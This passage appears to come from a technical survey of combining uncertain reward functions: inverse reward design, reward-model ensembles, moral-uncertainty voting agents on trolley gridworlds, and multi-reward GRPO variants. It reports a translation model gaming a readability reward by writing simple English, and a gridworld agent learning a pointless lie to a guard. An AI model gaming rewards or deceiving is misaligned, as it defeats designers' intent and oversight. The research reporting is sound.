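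The ambiguity is worse if a person answers some questions more carefully than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who pay more attention to some comparisons than others and have default answers that they give out of habit. For the 73 per cent preference, the difference in value could be 1 with full attention or 2 with half as much. It could be zero if the person favours x only out of habit, or −1 if a strong habit outweighs their considered view. The paper proves that suitable defaults can make any reward function fit any set of choice probabilities. More comparisons, a larger reward model or a prior over rewards cannot resolve the ambiguity without an assumption that separates value from attention and habit.

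Two other papers show what kind of information would fix the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that learn both a score and a noise level for each answer. Doubling all the scores and noise levels leaves every predicted preference the same, but two additional constraints per answer, called anchors, determine both. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that known margins between answers, in the reward's own units, can also recover the scale if the comparisons link the answers in a suitable loop. Both methods need someone to provide facts about amounts, which comparisons alone don't contain. That is practical when a rater can score answers on a fixed scale, but it doesn't help the agent with R and W unless the two supervisors mean the same thing by a point on the scale.

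### Inverse Reward Design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply this kind of inference to reward functions that people write down. They observe that designers usually have particular situations in mind when they write a reward. The written reward, or *proxy*, is good evidence of what they want in those situations and poor evidence about anything else. The robot should therefore keep a posterior over the true reward functions that could have led the designer to write this proxy.

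They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many squares of each type of ground a route crosses. If a robot that optimizes the proxy in the training environment ends up with average feature counts φ, the probability that the designer writes this proxy is proportional to

e^(β × w·φ),

where w is the list of true weights and w·φ is the true value of the robot's behaviour in training. Suppose the designer can choose between only two proxies, which lead to behaviour with true values of 5 and 4. With β at 1, the designer writes the better one 73 per cent of the time. Here β measures the designer's skill, and since it appears only in a product with w, doubling it has the same effect as doubling all the true weights. The prior over w has to supply the scale.

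By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of w is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a designer whose true weights are w would write this proxy. Calculating this likelihood exactly requires solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One uses only a random sample of those proxies. The other infers the reward as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour the proxy leads to in training, where β is larger for a more skilful designer.

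"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, so the designer did not think of penalizing lava. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. Every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour in a world without lava, so the designer's proxy reward gives no evidence about that weight.

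In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of ground, including lava. In another, two sensors agreed during training, but in the tests one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers per square and no label for lava. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and either fitted a formula to 1,000 examples or attached these rewards to the output of a program that classified the ground.

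Robots that used the posterior and planned cautiously entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. Both did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. The method also depends on the list of possible reward functions including something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

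The caution was essential because averaging the reward functions would have discarded the robot's uncertainty about them. If the prior treats positive and negative weights on lava alike, the average weight is zero, and a robot that maximizes expected reward will cross lava whenever that shortens the route.

### Reference points in worst-case planning

The Lavaland robots drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chose the route with the highest worst-case score across the sample. Once a function is in the sample, its probability makes no difference. A larger sample is more likely to include improbable functions, so it tends to make the robot more pessimistic. Worst-case planning also violates independence. In the running example, A and D each have a lowest score of 0, but a coin toss between them has expected scores of 10 on R and 30 on W, so its lowest score is 10.

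Another difficulty is that adding a constant to one reward function can change the result of worst-case planning, though not of expected-reward planning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that people's choices identify only differences in value, so they cannot determine this constant.

In the running example, the lowest scores are 0 for A, 12 for B, 15 for C, 0 for D and −140 for E, so the worst-case rule picks C. Subtracting 60 from every W score doesn't change what W implies about choices, but the lowest scores become −60, −48, −36, 0 and −200, and the rule picks D.

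Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed the problem and concluded that each reward function needs a reference point, a score to subtract so that zero means the same thing on every function. Different reference points can lead to any of the four options on the Pareto frontier.

| Reference point | Subtract from R | Subtract from W | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table's own zeros | 0 | 0 | C |
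| Doing nothing, as in the section on bargaining | 10 | 0 | B |
| The average of the five options | 11 | −8.8 | A |
| Option E | 2 | −140 | A |
| Option D | 0 | 60 | D |

If the reference point is an option on the frontier, the rule always picks it, because every alternative does worse on at least one function. The reference point has the same role as the disagreement point in bargaining, and is just as hard to justify. Choosing a reference point also doesn't remove the need for a common unit. With the table's zeros, multiplying W by 1.5 changes the choice from C to B.

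An appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* compares three reference points. The first sets the score of the robot's starting state to zero on every function, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. The second uses the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, so the robot falls back on similar behaviour. The third subtracts the logarithm of the sum of e^score over all possible routes, which adjusts for how much reward each function makes available. This logarithm is about 20.1 for R and 60 for W, close to each function's highest score, so the rule almost minimizes the largest regret and chooses D.

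The reference point based on training behaviour did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually allowed the robot to find a route like those it already knew. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. This seems right. Falling back on familiar behaviour is safe where that behaviour is still possible, but the result is not evidence that familiar behaviour is the correct zero point for every reward function.

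The robots in the comparison also did much better when they found the worst case separately for each step of a route. If a single reward function supplies the worst case for the whole route, at least one function in the sample must penalize every dangerous type of ground. With a separate worst case for each step, different functions can cover different dangers, so the robot guards against a combination of penalties that might not belong to any one hypothesis in its sample.

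### Putting reward functions on one scale

When a task has many steps, a designer can rewrite its reward function in more ways than by adding a constant or changing the unit. For example, the designer can add a bonus for entering a room and subtract the same amount, adjusted for delay, when the robot leaves. This technique, called *potential shaping*, changes the rewards for individual steps without changing which policies are better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping and a change of unit together correspond exactly to positive affine transformations of a route's total reward, which is the same freedom von Neumann and Morgenstern found in utility functions.

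Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of methods for comparing reward functions despite this freedom. The name is short for "standardised reward comparison". The method has three steps:

1. Rewrite each function in a standard form, so that functions which differ only by shaping, or by changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same, become identical. One way is to subtract the value that a random policy would get from each state and add the discounted value it would get from the next.
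2. Divide the result by a measure of its size.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardized functions.

The division in step 2 is a normalization like those in earlier sections. Skalse and colleagues allow size to be measured as the difference between the best and worst policies' expected totals, which gives the candidates equal ranges. They also allow the square root of the sum of squares, which is similar to giving the candidates equal variances.

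The distance between two reward functions can be measured in a way that provably gives two guarantees. A small distance limits how much anyone could lose by relying on one function when the other is true, and a large distance means that some choice based on one would be costly if the other were true. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. Any two measures with both guarantees differ only by bounded factors.

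These results settle much about distance, but they help little in choosing weights. The guarantees hold for every permitted measure of size and express losses as a share of the true function's range, so they give no reason to prefer one measure over another. Bounded factors don't matter when deciding whether two reward functions are roughly alike, but they do matter in a choice as close as the one between A and B, where equalising ranges leads to A and equalising variances leads to B.

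Skalse and colleagues also tested 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for *EPIC*, an earlier measure, 0.856 for a STARC measure that used sums of squares, and 0.873 for one that used sums of absolute values instead. The choice of size measure can make a much larger difference, since one version of EPIC had a correlation of only 0.052. Such tests might help to choose a measure for comparing reward functions, but they don't show which measure gives the right compromise between those functions.

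The result of a comparison also depends on which cases it covers. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) explains that EPIC removes shaping and then computes a distance from the correlation between the two functions. Across the five options in the running example, R and W have a correlation of 0.27, which suggests mild agreement. Without E, the correlation is −0.99, which is almost complete opposition. R and W agree that E is terrible and disagree about nearly everything else, so including E hides the conflict that the agent has to resolve.

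Nyanhongo and colleagues address a related problem, which is that real data leaves out many conceivable moves. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable moves from one square to another, but a robot that can only step to a neighbouring square will make fewer than 400 of them. The missing moves distort the averages that EPIC uses to remove shaping. Their own measure adds terms that make it less sensitive to missing moves. They criticize STARC because its standard form requires estimating the value of a policy, which can take nearly as much computation as the training that these comparisons are meant to avoid.

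### Ensembles of reward models

Nobody can list all the reward functions that fit the data for a modern language model, so developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat this *ensemble* as a rough sample from the posterior. If eight of ten training runs lead to something like W and two to something like R, the average gives W a weight of 0.8. The probabilities then come from chance differences between training runs, and the units from whatever scale each run happens to produce.

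An ensemble of reward models can separate uncertainty about which model is right from division among people. *AERO* (2026) measures the uncertainty of the average prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. Suppose two models each give a 50 per cent chance that people will prefer one answer to another. The difference is zero, because the models agree that people are divided. If one model says 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but the difference is about 0.53 bits. More data could show which model is right, so this disagreement between models is the uncertainty that a posterior over reward functions should contain.

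Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained an ensemble of ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and measured how much their scores varied. The models scored answers from 1 to 20. The table gives the median variance across the ten models, first for the score of the answer people preferred and then for the difference between that score and the rejected answer's score.

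| Type of prompt | Variance of the score | Variance of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 means that the scores typically differ from their average by about 2 points. Much of this variation doesn't affect a choice between two answers, because a constant that one model adds to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other to get the lead. On reasoning prompts, the scores varied across models almost as much as on other prompts, but the lead hardly varied. The variance in the lead may still overstate the real disagreement, since two models that ranked every pair alike but used different units would also give different leads.

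*RewardUQ* (2026) recommends that developers who use an ensemble's spread to measure uncertainty push each model's scores towards an average of zero, because standard training ignores the constants. Developers often overlook this step. The paper also compared ensembles with other ways of estimating uncertainty, including a single model with a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer. That method performed best in most of the tests, but no method performed best in all of them, and the choice of starting language model mattered more than the choice of method.

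The units of the scores also matter. *DARC* (2026) subtracts each reward model's average score for a prompt and divides by its standard deviation for that prompt. This is the narrow version of variance normalization, with candidate answers in place of options. If a reward model's scores barely differ across the answers to one prompt but differ widely for another, the method rescales both sets to the same spread. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) sets each model's average and unit on a separate dataset. This is closer to the broad version and preserves the difference in spread between the two prompts.

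Developers also have to decide how to combine the scores. Common rules use the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula,

−b × log(average of e^(−score/b)),

where b sets the degree of caution. A very large b gives the average, and a b close to zero gives the lowest score. For the agent with R and W, the formula gives C 19.9 and D 16.9 when b is 20, and C 20.2 and D 27.2 when b is 50, so the choice switches from C to D. Like the scores, b has a unit, and anyone who rescales the scores without rescaling b also changes how cautious the rule is. Hahami and colleagues suggest using a number that developers already choose, the strength of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. This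 avoids an extra setting, though they acknowledge that the two numbers have different purposes and need not be equal.

The variance penalty is accurate if the scores follow a bell curve, but it can be far too harsh otherwise. D has an average score of 36 and a variance of 864, so with b at 10 its penalized score is −7.2. But D scores 0 on one function and 60 on the other, so no belief about which function is right could justify a score below 0. Hahami and colleagues add that the approach depends on whether the ensemble's spread matches its errors. With only five models, the estimate of the variance is typically off by about 71 per cent.

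Banerjee and colleagues instead subtract a baseline from each answer's average score and divide by the variance, so that uncertain scores have less influence on training. They measured how often training left a language model worse than it started, as judged by a separate reward model built from human preferences. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters under five limits on how far training could change it. The model got worse in 28 to 64 per cent of cases with ordinary training, 27 to 62 per cent with a variance penalty, and 5 to 7 per cent with their method. The gains were smaller for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and absent under one of the two tightest limits.

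The method's caution can conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose two reward models give answer X scores of 17 and 23, answer Y scores of 14 and 16, and answer Z scores of −1 and 1. X's scores have a variance of 9 and Y's have a variance of 1, so after the adjustment X scores about 1.3 and Y about 6.8. Training then favours Y, even though both models score X higher. One can defend this as a precaution against errors in the ensemble, but not as a compromise between hypotheses when one of them is assumed to be right.

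Ensemble members also share mistakes because they learn from similar data. Afrin and Shihab calculate how much averaging helps when errors are correlated. If ten models have equally large errors with an average correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as that of 1.8 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 2.

The models' disagreement doesn't reveal the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any pattern of scores to the true quality of the answers and subtracting the same pattern from every model's error. The observed scores stay the same, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct. If every model in an ensemble had learned W and none had learned R, they would all prefer D, and no one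 could tell from their scores that commitments were missing.

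## Learning agents tested on trolley problems

Reward-learning agents get their probabilities from data, but in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman set the credences by hand and trained agents to act on two moral theories with no common unit. This was an early test of aggregation rules in agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent takes many small steps rather than picking one outcome from a list like A to E, and the value of each step depends on what the agent will do afterwards.

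### Trolleys on a grid

In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. Someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will hit one person instead. Ecoffet and Lehman turned this into a *gridworld*, a simple simulation on a grid of squares. The agent moves one square at a time while the trolley rolls towards a fork. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley takes the side track. The number of people on the main track, X, varies from 1 to 10 between episodes.

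Three other versions add options. In the double trolley problem, two people are on the side track, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. In the guard version, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. In the last version, the agent can trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people.

Utilitarianism subtracts a point for each person harmed. Deontology, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing the man as worse than diverting the trolley.

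| Outcome | Version | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | All | −X | 0 |
| Throw the switch, harming one person | Classic and doomsday | −1 | −1 |
| Throw the switch, harming two people | Double | −2 | −1 |
| Push the large man | Double | −1 | −4 |
| Trigger doomsday | Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

As with R and W, credences alone cannot serve as the weights. With ten people on the track in the classic version, the agent needs a 10 per cent credence in utilitarianism to throw the switch. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten would raise that threshold to 53 per cent.

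### Voting with a budget

In *Nash voting*, each theory has a voter, a small neural network trained to get the highest total score by that theory's standards. At each step, the voter casts a positive or negative vote of any size on each possible move. The agent weights the votes by the credences in the theories and makes the move with the highest total. In the main experiments, every voter starts the episode with the same budget, and each vote reduces it by the size of the vote, so a voter that casts large votes early has less influence later. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no voter can improve on by changing its own strategy alone, not to Nash's bargaining solution.

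In an example from the conference slides for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a voter whose theory has 20 per cent credence casts 1 vote for doing nothing and −2 for throwing the switch, at a cost of 3. A voter whose theory has 80 per cent credence casts −0.5 and 1, at a cost of 1.5. Weighted by credence, doing nothing gets 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 and throwing the switch gets 0.4, so the agent throws the switch.

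Ecoffet and Lehman considered using credences to set the budgets instead, but found that splitting a theory in two could then change the result. Suppose a vote uses up an amount of budget equal to the square of its size, and deontology has 40 per cent credence and utilitarianism 60 per cent. With budgets of 0.4 and 0.6, they can cast votes of up to 0.63 and 0.77, and utilitarianism wins. If the designer splits deontology into two kinds with 20 per cent credence each, these can cast votes of up to 0.45 each, or 0.89 together, and deontology wins. Multiplying the votes by the credences avoids this.

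The classic trolley problem contains only one decision worth using votes on. Both voters learned to use all their votes on it, however small the difference in score, so the theory with more than half the credence won whether there were two people on the track or ten. Nash voting was therefore insensitive to the stakes, but it became somewhat sensitive to them when an episode contained two trolley problems in a row and each voter had a single supply of votes for both. If few people were on the track in the first problem, a voter could save its votes for the second, which was likely to matter more.

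In the double trolley problem, throwing the switch is an obvious compromise when ten people are on the main track. It scores −2 on utilitarianism, close to the best score of −1, and −1 on deontology, close to the best score of 0. Apart from minor artefacts of training, Nash voting never chose it, because a voter with more than half the credence can outbid its opponent and need not compromise. Likewise, the agent with R and W would choose D, because W has 60 per cent of the credence.

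The voters could do this partly because they knew their opponent. In a further experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman trained each voter to represent a theory picked at random from utilitarianism, deontology and an altered deontology that scored pushing the man at −1 and throwing the switch at −4. These voters could not predict exactly how the other side would vote, and the agent sometimes chose the compromise.

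### Variance voting over many steps

*Variance voting* removes the strategy by computing each theory's votes from its scores. For theory i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total score the agent can expect if it makes move a in state s and then follows its current policy. Let μᵢ(s) be the average of these values over the k possible moves. The agent makes the move with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ,

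where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and

σᵢ² = the average over visited states of (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))².

This resembles the broad version of variance normalization, because σ is the same in every state. But the average covers the states the agent's own policy visits, rather than all the decisions it might have faced.

Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from Nash voting. Suppose a voter has to report its theory's true values, but may choose their scale and add a constant, and each vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size. The constant doesn't affect which move wins, so the voter picks the one that uses the least budget, which makes its votes average zero. It then makes the votes as large as its budget allows. If all the voters have the same budget and the sequence of states is fixed, their votes end up with the same average variance. This result depends on the squaring.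 Under the rule that the main Nash voting experiments used to deduct votes from the budget, the same argument would equalize the mean absolute deviation from the median.

Once training has settled, the weights Cᵢ/σᵢ are constant, so the agent behaves like one that maximizes a single weighted sum of the theories and therefore satisfies the Pareto condition. Changing the credences alters the exchange rate between theories directly, and also indirectly, because it changes the policy, the states the agent visits and hence σ. To handle this, Ecoffet and Lehman trained the agents on many credences and supplied the credences as an input, so that a designer could revise them later without retraining.

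The guard version shows why Q has to be based on the agent's actual policy. Q-learning, a common method, assumes that the best possible move will follow. When it is applied to each theory separately, this means the move that theory ranks highest. Utilitarianism then votes strongly for lying to the guard, since pushing the man would save several people. But deontology often wins the next vote, so the agent doesn't push the man and has lied for nothing, which neither theory recommends. Ecoffet and Lehman instead used Sarsa, which learns from the move the agent actually makes next. This eliminated the pointless lie, except in rare cases that they attribute to imperfect training.

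A second problem is harder to solve. Because σ depends on the policy and the policy depends on σ, both can keep changing indefinitely. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally credible theories that favor opposite first moves by the same margin. Whichever theory's move is chosen, the next decision has higher stakes under that theory than under the other. This raises that theory's σ and lowers its weight, so the policy switches to the other theory's first move after the update. The same then happens in reverse. A policy that makes each first move half the time would be stable, but their algorithm looks for a single best move and can never reach it. They suggest another algorithm that might, but they don't test it.

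### Stakes, compromise and doomsday

Variance voting took account of the stakes in the classic problem because it averages over episodes. The narrow version of the rule would not have done so. With two options it only compares credences, so the threshold credence in utilitarianism would be 50 per cent whenever X, the number of people on the track, is above 1. Under variance voting, if each episode consisted of one choice between the two options and X were equally likely to lie anywhere from 1 to 10, σ would be about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The threshold would then be 84 per cent with two people on the track and 37 per cent with ten.

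Variance voting also chose the compromise in the double trolley problem when the credences were fairly close, and more often as X rose. The same simplified calculation ranks the switch first when the credence in utilitarianism is between 57 and 80 per cent with three people on the track, and between 14 and 80 per cent with ten.

But variance voting failed the doomsday test. In many situations, the presence of the doomsday option made the agent do nothing instead of throwing the switch, even though both theories rank doomsday last and the agent never triggered it. Doomsday was an irrelevant alternative, like E in the running example. Under a narrow variance rule, removing E raises the exchange rate from 0.18 to 0.52 and changes the choice from B to D.

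With ten people on the track, the effect is easy to calculate for one state. Without doomsday, utilitarianism scores the switch at −1 and doing nothing at −10, and the threshold is 50 per cent. Adding a score of −300 raises utilitarianism's standard deviation from 4.5 to 138.9, so its 9-point preference for the switch shrinks from 2 standard deviations to 0.065. Deontology's standard deviation rises only from 0.5 to 4.5, and its 1-point preference for doing nothing shrinks from 2 to 0.222. The agent now throws the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds

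0.222 / (0.222 + 0.065) = 77 per cent.

This is a simplification, because the agents in the paper averaged over all the states they visited and had four possible moves in each. Averaging over X makes the shift larger at ten people, as the last two columns of this table show. Each figure is the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent throws the switch.

| People on the track | One state, no doomsday | One state, doomsday | Averaged, no doomsday | Averaged, doomsday |
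|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 97% | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 50% | 89% | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 50% | 77% | 37% | 78% |

The doomsday option did not affect Nash voting in this test. Voters can use their budgets to decide between the switch and doing nothing, without using any votes on an option that nobody supports.

Using only the Pareto frontier would exclude doomsday here, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favors doomsday would bring it back, even with a tiny credence. They leave open whether one could calculate the variance using only the moves the policy actually makes.

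They also argue against drawing lots with a doomsday case. Suppose the agent has 0.1 per cent credence in a theory that favours shutting down the internet forever. If it picks a theory at random before every step, in proportion to its credences, it has a 63 per cent chance of picking this one within 1,000 steps. Drawing once for a whole policy would reduce the risk, but different teams might deploy many agents, and each revision of the credences would require a new draw. This is a serious problem for any rule that lets a theory with little credence decide by lottery, including the lottery tickets of Moral Marketplace Theory.

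### How much the experiments establish

Ecoffet and Lehman used two theories, wrote the scores by hand, and trained each variant once. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases they published the map of choices that they judged closest to the equilibrium. They could not estimate how often the same faults would arise in a realistic setting, or tell whether people would approve of the agents' choices.

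Even so, one clear counterexample is enough to show that a rule can ignore the stakes or respond to an option nobody would take. Arithmetic confirms the doomsday result without training an agent. The more distinctive contribution is about sequences of decisions. Philosophers who recommend equal variances usually start with a list of options and their scores. A learning agent has to estimate those scores while the compromise changes them, so it can end up telling a pointless lie or switching endlessly between two policies.

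### Later work

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, replaced the handwritten moral scores with a language model's judgements. Their agents had two simple tasks. In one, a robot crosses a grid to fetch milk, and should comfort five crying babies without waking six sleeping ones. In the other, a driver should avoid collisions, stay in lane and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. After the agents had learned the main goal, the researchers fine-tuned them on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts from the standpoint of five moral outlooks: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice.

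Each outlook assigns the possible moves percentages of belief that add up to 100. This puts the outlooks on a common scale but loses the stakes, since an outlook can give a move 90 per cent whether it affects someone's nap or someone's life. To combine the percentages, Dubey and colleagues borrow a method for merging the readings of several sensors, which gives less weight to an outlook that conflicts with the rest and treats agreement as extra evidence. If all five outlooks give one of two moves 60 per cent, the combined figure is 0.6⁵/(0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or 88 per cent. This is reasonable for independent sensors observing the same fact, but much less so for moral theories. Reducing the influence of a theory that disagrees with the others also conflicts with the idea that influence should depend on credence.

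The sensor method met most of the moral goals better than a majority vote, the average belief or the highest belief, but not the goal of staying in lane. Dubey and colleagues chose those goals, so the comparison measures how well each method met them, not how fair the compromise was. They did not test Nash voting or variance voting. The language model's versions of the theories are also questionable, because its consequentialist driver tended to stay in lane and rescued fewer grandmothers than the others.

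In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained language models to apply one chosen moral theory consistently to unfamiliar dilemmas. On scenarios unlike those in training, a measure of agreement with the chosen theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. Models like these might score options more faithfully under each theory, but an agent would still need a rule for combining the scores.

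Szabo and Modgil argue that context should affect how much each theory counts, an objection that applies to the fixed credences. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital can save either one patient or a store of insulin. The country is under blockade, and the insulin will save more lives only if the blockade continues, but the robot has little time or computing power to predict whether it will. They would therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism for the option of saving the insulin but not for the option of saving the patient. The agents on the trolley grid use the same credence for every move, however hard its consequences are to predict.

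Another approach avoids weights by putting the values in a strict order. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses a design of this kind by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The agent maximizes the first value and uses the second only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first. With R and W, it would choose D if W came first and A if R did, and could never choose B or C. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the order is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases a promise might matter more than the benefit to someone's welfare. A weighted sum can allow for this even with fixed weights, because it counts how much welfare is at stake and how serious the promise is.

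## Combining several rewards when training language models

Developers of language models also use weighted sums. They may reward a model for correct answers, for keeping to a length limit and for using the right format, and train it on the weighted total. They choose the weights, but each reward's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary.

A widely used training method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. With several rewards, it usually works as follows:

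1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Each reward function scores every answer, and the designer's weights turn these scores into one total per answer.
3. The method subtracts the group's average total from each total.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the totals.

The result is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an advantage measures only how an answer compares with others to the same prompt.

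Suppose a designer wants a model to solve maths problems correctly and briefly. Correctness scores 0 or 1, and brevity scores from 0 to 10. The designer cares more about correctness, so they give it a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Total | GRPO advantage | Advantage if each reward is normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | -1.39 | 1.74 |
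| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | -0.28 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0.28 | -2.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.39 | -1.74 |

GRPO makes the two wrong answers more likely because the brevity reward varies more than the correctness reward. The standard deviation is 3.16 for brevity and 1.5 for correctness, even after the designer multiplies correctness by 3. Correctness would need a weight above 8 for both correct answers to score higher than the wrong ones.

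The division in step 4 does not cause the problem. It divides every total in the group by the same number, so it leaves the relative weights unchanged, as Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*. GRPO applied the designer's weights to the unscaled rewards, which made a correct answer worth 3 points of brevity, presumably not what the designer meant. In the last column, each reward has the same standard deviation before the weights apply, and a correct answer is worth about 19 points of brevity.

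### MO-GRPO and equal influence

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a formula for the correlation between each reward and the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by the total reward's standard deviation. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. When rewards conflict, the one with the smaller standard deviation can even correlate negatively with the advantage. In the maths example, the correlation between correctness and the GRPO advantage is -0.83.

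MO-GRPO applies the narrow version of variance normalization to the answers in each group, then adds the rewards with equal weights. This makes both correlations 0.71.

The main experiment trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese was to read. Before training, the models scored 0.65 to 0.67 on accuracy and 0.66 to 0.70 on readability. After training, a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model.

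| Model | Method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability, the reward with the larger spread, but lowered accuracy. In one case the Llama model rewrote a sentence in simpler English instead of translating it into Japanese, and the output scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words.

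Much of the difference came from this loophole. When Llama translated into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for using the wrong language, these figures fell to 1.2 per cent for GRPO and 0.6 per cent for MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini then preferred the trained models to the untrained one 71.5 per cent of the time for GRPO and 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO. Fixing the faulty reward therefore gave most of the benefit of rescaling.

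Giving rewards equal influence can also mean that training barely changes the model. In another test, one reward came from a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores stayed close to where they started, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying close to the untrained model the best outcome when both rewards matter and conflict, but a designer who cared more about the first reward might prefer GRPO's result.

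They defend equal influence as practical because it keeps the model from ignoring a reward and saves designers from tuning scales by hand. These benefits don't show that readability matters as much as accuracy. The principle of equal say applies to candidates in which an agent has equal credence, but the rewards for readability and accuracy are two parts of what the designer wants, not rival hypotheses about it.

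Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixing each reward's mean and variance in advance, using older translation data. This worked almost as well, and they conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than rescaling within each group. But means and variances differ between kinds of text, so using those from one kind can make training on another unstable.

### GDPO and lost distinctions

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalize each reward separately, but then they apply the designer's weights, add the results, and rescale the sums across the whole training batch. They object to GRPO mainly because it loses information. Suppose two answers are scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the first answer earns neither. GRPO gives the second answer an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

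This example concerns how strongly the model should learn from different prompts, not how the rewards compare. GRPO also treats two answers to the same prompt alike if their totals are equal. GDPO usually doesn't, as *BalCapRL* (2026) proves for a closely related method. But a tie is a fault only if the weights are wrong. An agent that accepts an exchange rate of 1/4 in the running example has no reason to prefer B to C or C to B. GDPO also takes a weighted sum within each group, with each weight divided by a standard deviation, so it produces ties of its own.

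Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on using software tools, solving maths problems and writing code. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool use and a 7-billion-parameter model on the other tasks. AIME is a mathematics competition, and CodeContests is a set of programming problems.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
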